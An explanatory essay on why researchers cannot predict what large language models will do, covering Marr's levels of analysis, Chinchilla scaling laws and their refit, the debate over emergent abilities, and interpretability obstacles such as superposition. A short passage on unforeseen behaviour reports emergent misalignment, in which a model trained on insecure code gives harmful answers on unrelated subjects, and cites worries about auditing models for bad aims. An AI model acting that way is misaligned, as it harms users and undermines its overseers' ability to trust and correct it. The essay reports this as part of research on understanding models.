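# Why researchers lack analytical models of what large language models do

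## What would an analytical model of a language model be?

An analytical model is a short description of a system, in defined terms, from which its behaviour in new cases can be worked out. Physicists have analytical models of pendulums and gases. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Anyone with a copy of one can read every number inside it and record all its output, but nobody has an analytical model from which to work out how it will respond to a prompt (an input text) that nobody has tried. It isn't obvious what an analytical model of one would even look like, and the question makes little sense without some idea of how the networks work.

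### How a language model works

The network works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models are variants of the transformer, in which each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, adds information from the lists of earlier tokens to each token's list. The second transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again for each new token.

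Some of the numbers in this computation, called parameters or weights, stay the same for every input. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. The network computes the other numbers, called activations, anew as it processes each input.

Nobody knows how to choose good parameters in advance. Developers start with random values, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the procedure, and give the network snippets of real text with one task, to predict the next word. After each attempt a separate algorithm nudges the parameters in a direction that makes the correct answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. In symbols, this stage (pretraining) looks for parameters θ that make the following sum small:

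−Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the actual token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the network assigned to it based on the preceding tokens. A token assigned a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one assigned 1/100 adds 4.6.

Later training adjusts the same parameters using sample answers to instructions, people's ratings of answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Developers choose the design, the data and the training algorithm, but training sets the parameters. None of the developers' code specifies what the finished model should do when asked to summarise a contract.

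### What the pendulum formula does

Hang a weight on a string of length L, pull it a little to one side and let go. Gravity pulls it back with a force that, for small swings, grows in proportion to the distance from the middle. The force per unit of distance is mg/L, where m is the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. A spring of stiffness k pulls on a weight in the same way, and a weight on a spring takes 2π√(m/k) to go back and forth once. Put mg/L in place of k and the mass cancels:

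T = 2π√(L/g)

The period T depends only on length and gravity, not on properties such as colour or material. The physics textbook chapter *Oscillatory Motion and Waves* describes this simplicity as the interesting thing about the result. A one-metre pendulum takes 2.0 seconds on Earth and 4.9 on the Moon, where g is about a sixth as large. A physicist could have calculated the Moon figure long before anyone went there. The derivation also shows where the formula stops working, because it assumes swings of less than about 15 degrees. The error is under half a per cent at 15 degrees, but at 90 degrees the real pendulum takes about 18 per cent longer than the formula gives.

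Besides doing the algebra, somebody had to pick the period of a pendulum as the quantity worth predicting and length as a quantity that governs it. The formula leaves out nearly everything else, and an analytical model of a language model would have to be just as selective. It might predict only some aspect of a reply, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or whether the model refuses a request, rather than the exact words. But nobody has settled which aspects of a language model's output are worth predicting, or which quantities govern them.

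People also differ in whether they want such a model to describe, explain or predict. Describing a system means stating a regularity in its behaviour more briefly than by listing the cases. Explaining it means identifying the factors that produce the regularity, so that one can tell what would have happened had they been different. Predicting means getting a new case right before observing it. The pendulum formula does all three, but a model can do one without the others. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), lists snowflakes and economies among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. A physicist can explain why a snowflake has six arms but cannot predict what the next one will look like. Prediction can also improve without explanation. Amodei notes that AI systems have improved the prediction of DNA and protein data, but the patterns they find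 often give biologists no insight.

### Why the network's own code is not enough

No description of a language model could be more accurate than the model itself, meaning its code and the values of all its parameters. Running it on the same prompt with the same random draws produces the same reply, apart from small rounding differences between chips.

A language model's code and parameters, though, are no shorter than the model they describe. The code that defines a transformer is short, and nearly all of the length is parameters, which may well compress the training text but do not compress the model. As an explanation, the code and parameters provide a record of billions of multiplications without showing which ones mattered. They also can't be used to predict an output without running the model to produce it.

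Running the model may be good enough for a single prompt, but it can't establish a claim about all prompts of some kind, such as that a model will never give usable instructions for making a weapon. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of twenty tokens, far too many to run, whereas the pendulum formula covers every length of string. Quanta Magazine compares the readings that researchers can take from a model to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron. Even data this detailed doesn't explain the model's behavior or make it practical to predict how the model will respond to new prompts.

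### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, thought this was the normal situation with complex systems. Marr (1982) gives the example of gas in a bottle. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature, pressure and density rather than with one equation per particle, and then try to show that this description is consistent in principle with the microscopic one. Marr observed in *Visual Information Processing* that the thermodynamic description came first and the mechanisms afterwards. The order is reversed with language models, because engineers had the elementary components from the start but still lack a higher-level description comparable to thermodynamics.

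Marr proposed three levels for explaining a machine that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level, the computational, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions provably define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as using Arabic numerals and carrying. The bottom level, implementation, covers the physical parts, such as wheels or wires. A child adding on paper may be following the same algorithm as the register with quite different hardware, so knowing one level is not enough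 to know the others.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. With next-word prediction as the task, it comes out roughly like this:

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the machine compute, and why? | Sums, because addition fits the rules of shopping | A probability for each possible next token, because pretraining favours accurate ones |
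| Algorithmic | With what representations and steps? | Arabic numerals, with carrying | Mostly unknown |
| Implementation | In what physical or numerical form? | Wheels or wires | Parameters, activations and matrix multiplications on chips |

An account at the top level can already produce predictions. Ku and colleagues recount an analysis by McCoy and others that starts from the training objective alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to the probability of the answer as a piece of text, multiplied by the probability of the question given that answer. When the network's estimate of the second probability is uncertain, the first will have more influence. So a language model should do better when the right answer is a common string of text, even in tasks such as counting, where an answer's frequency in text has no bearing on whether it is right.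 GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, fitted the prediction. When counting the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time if the answer was 29. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, and 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable run of words.

Those error rates come from an old model and are weak evidence about current ones. The reasoning is still a small example of what an analytical model would provide, since a behaviour followed from a short premise and experiments then confirmed it. However, the premise predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and nothing in it implies 17 per cent as against 70.

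An analysis at the top level can also reveal behaviours that it cannot explain. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one. GPT-4's probability judgements systematically broke rules of this kind, in a pattern that resembled people's errors. We can use probability theory to identify the errors, but to explain their pattern we need to know the procedure that produced them.

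Marr's levels can apply to either the learning process or the trained network, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that earlier writers on machine learning had applied them to the learning process. In one such analysis, of a network that learns to act for reward, the computational level is the task of choosing the actions that bring the most reward, the algorithmic level is the learning algorithm, and the implementation level covers the architecture and software settings. Engineers know all of this because they wrote it. But someone with a complete account of how training adjusts the parameters can still know nothing about the procedure those parameters carry out.

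### The case that nothing is missing

One could object that there is no gap, since every operation in a transformer is elementary arithmetic, the training objective fits on one line, and people designed both. Similar reasoning underlies the remark that language models are just pattern-matching engines. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a preprint by Kelly, reports that this is the usual shorthand among researchers, journalists and engineers.

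The objection is correct, but it meets only the first of the three demands, description, and only for transformers as a class. A few pages of code specify exactly how any transformer computes each number from the ones before. But a transformer with random parameters performs the same operations as a trained one and outputs gibberish. The difference between gibberish and a competent summary therefore lies in the parameter values. Knowing the operations cannot explain that difference, and cannot predict what a given set of values will do with a new prompt without running the model. Kelly compares the shorthand to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river takes the course it does. Marr made a related point in *Vision*, that nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers.

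Kelly thinks the task and the hardware are both well understood, and only the middle level is missing. This probably overstates slightly how well the task is understood. Shoppers' expectations single out addition, but Kelly accepts that the pretraining objective does not single out one internal organisation that would serve it. And once developers have trained a model further on ratings and solved problems, "it predicts the next token" still describes the form of the output but no longer fully explains what the model computes and why.

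### What developers and researchers admit

Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has stated the gap plainly in public. He writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He adds that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviours, and so struggle to rule them out. But he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within five to ten years. His essay also calls for more research of a kind in which Anthropic has invested, so he has some motive to stress the need. Still, it would be odd for the head of a company to admit such ignorance about his own product if it were untrue.

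In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that every frontier laboratory now has a team assigned to work out what its own AI is doing. Anthropic's team says its goal is to find out how language models work internally. Google DeepMind describes its tools for this work as a microscope. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models for bad aims "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, perhaps ones for examining the models' internals.

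Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. A research goal shows little more than that the work is unfinished, and Hubinger's concern is with auditing, which is narrower than understanding. OpenAI's Sam Altman, quoted by Axios, says that no one fully understands the consequences of increasingly capable AI, which is a statement about effects rather than mechanism. It may be more telling that people in different places compare developing these systems to growing something. Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that they are grown more than built. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing" a model. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, talking to Quanta Magazine, used the comparison of a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

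### Whether a shorter theory has to exist

There may be no analytical model to find. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished problems that have a clean theory from problems solved by many processes acting at once, whose interaction is "its own simplest description". He suggested protein folding as an example of the second kind. Many influences act on the chain, but only a few matter at any moment, and those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave out some of these influences, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The promising work at the time simulated the whole process in detail.

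A language model might be like that. The obstacle would then be complexity rather than lack of access, and the parameters might be close to the shortest account available. But Marr also warned against accepting this conclusion too early. Failure to find a clean theory does not show that none exists, and a simple theory can underlie a large, clumsy set of processes that works. He thought of the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, and expected a system as big as human vision to have clean theories for some of its parts and none for others. The same may well be true of language models. GPT-4's better performance on common strings followed from a one-line objective, but there is no reason to assume either that all of its other behavior has an equally short derivation or that none of it does.

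## What can researchers predict about a model before testing it?

Developers have to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on before they know how good it will be. They can usually afford only one attempt at the largest sizes, so they have put a lot of work into predicting the result. Their predictions are best for a model's average error on ordinary text, and much less reliable for whether it can do a particular task. Nobody has a method for predicting a behaviour that no one has thought to test for.

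### A formula for average error

Dividing the sum of −log p that pretraining makes small by the number of tokens gives the average error per token, which researchers call the loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the size of the model, its training data or the computing power spent on it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

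L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore reduces the first term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the data reduces the second by about 18 per cent.

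For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

A/N^α = 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14 per cent (e^−1.94). The ideal predictor, with a loss of 1.69, would give it about 18 per cent.

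Hoffmann and colleagues built a model of this size, Chinchilla, to test their analysis. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the two models took about the same amount of computation to train. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, higher than Chinchilla's, so Chinchilla should be better despite being a quarter of the size. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. The largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, so the prediction was for a model more than four times as big as any of them.

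Like the pendulum formula, this one needs only two inputs. But Hoffmann and colleagues had to measure its exponents, which theorists have since tried to derive.

### How far to trust the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 results from a published scatter plot, using the position and colour of each dot. The 2022 constants fitted these results badly. Rounding was partly to blame: the paper gave β as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The new fit was:

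L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives 1.97 instead of 1.94, which is a small change. The gap is wider for a model with ten times the parameters and data, for which the 2022 constants give 1.81 and the new ones give 1.89.

The correction matters more for the decision that the formula was meant to inform. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade parameters against data, because the budget fixes the product ND. The loss is lowest when one per cent more parameters would help exactly as much as one per cent more data, which happens when

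αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With the new constants, both sides come to about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so its balance of size and training text was close to ideal. The 2022 constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the old fit recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20, the ratio that two other methods in the same 2022 paper supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly changes with the budget when α and β are nearly equal.

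In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used an earlier scaling law to recommend that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. Developers who followed the older recommendation trained large models on too little data.

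In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small models often give misleading scaling laws because their hyperparameters are poorly tuned. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training starts. The researchers fitted laws to tiny models, with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. So a scaling law describes the best model that developers can find at each size, and a badly tuned model may not follow it. They also found that, even with thorough tuning, small errors compound when one extrapolates from small models to large ones.

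### The dispute over sudden abilities

The loss is an average over every token, so a skill that matters a great deal to users may barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a network gave those answers rose from one in a thousand to nearly one, the network would have learned arithmetic, but its loss would fall by 0.0007, far less than the difference between the two fits of Chinchilla's loss.

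*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped.

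Another of their cases is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers had seen no improvement with size, and suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, and it scored well above chance, which showed that GPT-3's developers had misjudged what more scale would do.

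Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models get larger come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer of ten tokens, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right with probability p^10. If p is 50 per cent, the model gets only 0.1 per cent of answers right, so it will probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions. If p is 80 per cent, it gets 11 per cent right, and if p is 95 per cent, it gets 60 per cent right. As p improves steadily, the score therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

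They checked this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed the abilities that earlier researchers had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of them appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

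Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because many of their examples were classification tasks with no long answer to get partly right. In reply, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice answers from LaMDA, a family of Google models, by the squared error in the models' probabilities. This score gives partial credit for moving towards the right option, and the jumps disappeared there too.

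This seems a convincing account of why many published graphs look so abrupt, though the paper says plainly that language models may still have emergent abilities. It also acknowledges that its arithmetic falsely treats errors as independent. But most of the forecasting problem remains. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one that is 80 per cent correct, so the rise from 11 to 60 per cent in fully correct sums is a real change in what the model is good for. To forecast it, a developer would need to know in advance that accuracy per token on sums would reach 95 per cent, and the scaling law for ordinary text doesn't provide that number. Wei and colleagues had found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in models whose accuracy was still flat, but they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise.

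Luck in training can also make performance jump from one model size to the next. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They tested whether each model could add longer numbers than those it had trained on. At many sizes, the models did either well or poorly, with few in between. A researcher who trains one model per size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. For a task like this, the best possible forecast from size alone is a probability of success.

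### How often benchmark scores follow a trend

Graphs of famous jumps don't show how common irregular cases are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks and asked how many scores followed a simple curve when plotted against the loss. The form they looked for was

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x measures the model's error on a sample of text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved in this smooth and predictable way. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped late.

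The trends also changed with the experimental setup. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved smoothly while the scores of another group's models rose and fell, although both groups had trained on some of the same text. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one of two training datasets looked better when the loss was measured on web text, and the other looked better when it was measured on computer code.

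That 39 per cent comes from one set of models and could differ for others, and Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better techniques may improve on it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in training compute. The two findings are compatible, because a developer who changes little between small and large models can predict more, but the resulting formula may not hold for anyone else's models. Researchers still lack a statement of the conditions under which the trend will hold, like the pendulum formula's 15-degree limit.

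The loss may still be useful for comparing models. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or design. If this is right, a developer can know roughly what to expect of a model, but only after someone has tested another model with the same data and loss.

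*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple curves with a neural network that forecasts other networks' scores. Researchers trained it on published snapshots of models at various stages of training. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for fitted S-shaped curves, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. However, it needs some test results from a model before it can make a forecast, because its inputs include the accuracy that the model has already reached. It also does not explain the scores it predicts, since nobody has described how the forecasting network works.

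### Scores after reinforcement learning

Most models now go through a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, which uses problems that a program can check. This stage makes a model's successful attempts more likely, and researchers have to predict its effects too.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score near the top of the range for each amount of pretraining compute. For 10^24 operations, a little less than twice the compute used to train Chinchilla, they estimated attainable scores of 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. These estimates describe what good developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. A particular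 model may score well below them, and the attainable score can rise when somebody finds a better training method.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tried to link the stages directly, using chess because a program can check every move. They pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The loss on human games turned out to predict well how many puzzles a model would solve on its first attempt after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Over the range they studied, the score R followed

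R = R_ref + B·log₁₀(C/C_ref)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R_ref is the score at a reference amount C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase. B was larger for models that had pretrained on more games. The straight line can't continue for ever, because no score can pass 100 per cent, and the runs were too short to show where it would level off.

This is probably the closest result so far to a scaling law that covers both stages, though the models were small and nearly all the evidence is from chess. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern, scoring higher and improving faster after longer pretraining. The formula also describes only the average over many puzzles. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more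 likely.

A cheaper approach is to test the model partway through training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers gave pretrained models several attempts at each mathematics problem and counted the problems each model solved at least once. Models that did better on this count generally also did better after reinforcement learning. A developer could use the count to avoid an expensive reinforcement learning run on a weak model, but it can't replace a forecast made before the model exists.

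### Forecasts by experts

People also use their own judgement to forecast benchmark results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, compared such forecasts with results in 2026. It concluded that recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Scaling laws and expert forecasts start from different information, so the experts' errors aren't evidence against scaling laws. Anyone using the Chinchilla formula already knows the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). An expert asked about next year's scores has to guess how much companies will spend, which training methods they will invent, and what the resulting models will do. Still, if benchmark scores were easy to predict from published trends, one would expect informed people to err in both directions, but the median expert seems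 to have guessed too low.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

All of these forecasts need a test with a scoring rule, and most extend a series of earlier scores. Researchers have neither for a behaviour they have not foreseen. Wei and colleagues pointed out that language models can perform many tasks that developers did not explicitly train them for, and that the full range of such tasks is probably unknown. Unwanted behaviour can also be unforeseen. Scaling laws for loss or coding scores would have given researchers no reason to look for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

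Amodei's complaint that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviours is mostly about such cases. Once somebody has noticed a behaviour and written a test for it, researchers can plot the results against model size or loss like any other score, with the mixed success that Lourie, Hu and Cho found. Broader measures, such as general ability scales or the length of task a model can finish, may let one forecast cover more tasks, but somebody still has to choose which tasks to include.

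## Why do researchers lack such models when they can read every weight?

Secrecy only partly explains why researchers lack analytical models of large language models. Anyone can download the weights of some capable models, and the companies that keep theirs closed have no analytical models of them either. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that a mathematical theory of neural networks is emerging, and they think the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity. That complexity includes several separate problems, some of which look much easier to remove than others.

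### Nobody designed the mechanism

Training sets a language model's parameters, so no design document shows how the model adds numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover those mechanisms by explaining a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their interactions.

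Training keeps whatever lowers the error, and the resulting procedure may be one that no person would have written. For example, one small transformer learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total was more than 12. The network in effect turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using sines and cosines. Researchers understood this method only by studying the finished network. Image classifiers have learned cruder methods, such as identifying a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it.

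Trained networks also contain duplication that a designer would probably remove or at least document. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have found many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. They have also switched off part of a model and seen other components take over its function. Removing a part is therefore an unreliable way to learn what it does. If nothing changes, the part may be useless, or other components may have replaced it.

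But biologists have worked out how the heart pumps blood and how cells copy DNA, even though living things have no design documents either. People who study language models have an advantage over biologists because they can repeat an experiment exactly and change any number in the network, and they did eventually work out the clock arithmetic.

Researchers' work would be easier if different networks settled on similar mechanisms, because explaining one would help explain the rest. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different starting values, architectures and even training tasks learn similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as models get bigger and better. But recent work finds that the result depends heavily on how similarity is measured, so it isn't clear how far an explanation of one network would apply to others. The lack of a design probably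 makes the work slow rather than impossible.

### Neurons don't have fixed meanings

People usually start explaining a machine by dividing it into parts. Obvious candidates in a neural network are neurons, units whose activation is a single number, and attention heads, units within a layer that each carry out attention separately. Sharkey and colleagues report that neither works well as a part with its own job, because a single neuron or head tends to respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers seem too coarse a division, and some representations may spread across more than one layer.

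One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. The dimensions are the numbers the network has available to store features in.

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three features: that the text is in French, that it is legal, and that it is a question. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

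French = (1, 0)

Legal = (−1/2, √3/2)

Question = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network records the features of a text by adding up the arrows of those that are active (present). It reads a feature back by multiplying each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that feature's arrow, then adding the two results. Reading an arrow against itself gives 1, and reading it against either of the others gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees.

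If only French is active, the stored pair is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Both false readings are negative, so the network can remove them with a ReLU, a threshold that turns every negative number into zero. This leaves the correct readings, 1, 0 and 0, even though three features share two numbers.

If French and legal are both active, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87). Each reads only 0.5, so the network has the right features at half their strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and the network can't distinguish the text from a text with none of the features.

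| Active features | Readings for French, legal, question | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and legal | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A researcher who recorded only the first of the two stored numbers would see 1 for French text, −0.5 for legal text and −0.5 for a question. That number depends on three unrelated properties and doesn't represent any single one. Each property is represented by an arrow, and in a real model nobody knows in advance where the arrows point or how many there are.

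The benefits of this arrangement outweigh its errors only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active one time in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 1 per cent of the cases where at least one is. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to 57 per cent. Most properties of text are rare. For example, few passages are in French, and even fewer are about beekeeping.

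In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept as many as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones, with some interference between them, and sometimes arranged them as triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. Networks without the threshold never stored more features than they had dimensions.

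Elhage and colleagues made the data themselves, so they knew the true features and could be sure that superposition had occurred. Nobody can make the same check on a language model, because its true features are unknown and "feature" has no agreed formal definition. Simon and colleagues still listed that definition as an open problem in 2026. Elhage and colleagues also said it is very unclear what carries over from their work to real networks.

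Even a researcher who found all the features would have trouble with the connections between them. In the example with three arrows, the network's task is to pass each feature on unchanged, so only three connections serve a purpose, each of strength 1. But calculating the connections from the weights also gives six of strength −0.5, such as one from French to legal, which exist only because the arrows overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls these by-products interference weights.

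Interference weights are hard to ignore because they aren't always smaller than the real ones. This was true in both an early one-layer language model and a toy network that stored 128 features in 16 dimensions. Olah and colleagues found that training a simple toy network twice, with different random seeds, exposes the interference, because it differs between the two runs while the real connections come out alike. But the number of possible connections grows as the square of the number of features. Ten million features have a hundred trillion pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that a large model may need billions of features.

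They think interference may be the main thing preventing researchers from analysing a whole model rather than its response to one prompt at a time, though they ask readers to hold all of the note's claims with low confidence. In their toy networks, rules of thumb that need little computation picked out the important connections fairly well. Superposition at least has a definite structure, so someone who knows the arrows can work out the errors with simple arithmetic, as in the example with French and legal text. Researchers try to find the arrows in real models with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary.

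### The structure of text is part of the answer

A developer who trains the same transformer code on chess games and then on court judgments will get two very different models. An analytical model of either would therefore need to include facts about its training data as well as about transformers.

Simon and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no single way of learning can generalise well on completely arbitrary data. If language models do well on text they have never seen, text must have regularities that training exploits. It is difficult to say what those regularities are.

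Some statistical regularities of text are well known. By Zipf's law, the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. But shuffling all the words in a book leaves their frequencies unchanged, so Zipf's law holds equally well for the shuffled text and can't explain how a model summarises a chapter. Linguists know far more about grammar, but nobody has a mathematical description of text that covers sarcasm, legal argument and plausible excuses.

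Simon and colleagues invite readers to write a formula that tells dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. People built neural networks because they couldn't write formulas like that. So networks are most useful on tasks whose structure people can't describe, but explaining the networks would require describing that structure.

The same gap affects researchers' best formulas. Many researchers believe that the structure of the data largely determines the exponents in scaling laws such as Chinchilla's, but Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably predict these exponents in realistic settings. Most classical theory assumed very simple data.

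A complete theory of text may not be necessary. In many cases, models seem to learn from a fairly small set of statistics of their data, and a theory might need only those. For instance, the prediction about GPT-4's letter counting used only one fact about the text, that some answers are more common than others. But Simon and colleagues treat which statistics these are as an open question, and the few that are enough for counting letters may not help predict how a model summarises contracts.

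### Finding the smallest mechanism is hard

Even if researchers had settled on the right parts, they would still have to find out which of them produce a particular behaviour. A circuit is a set of connected parts proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour, and it explains little unless it is small. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how much computing it takes to find one.

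One version of the problem is to find a set of neurons, within a given size limit, that still produces the network's original output for a single input when all the other neurons are removed. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible sets, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Language models have far more than 300 neurons.

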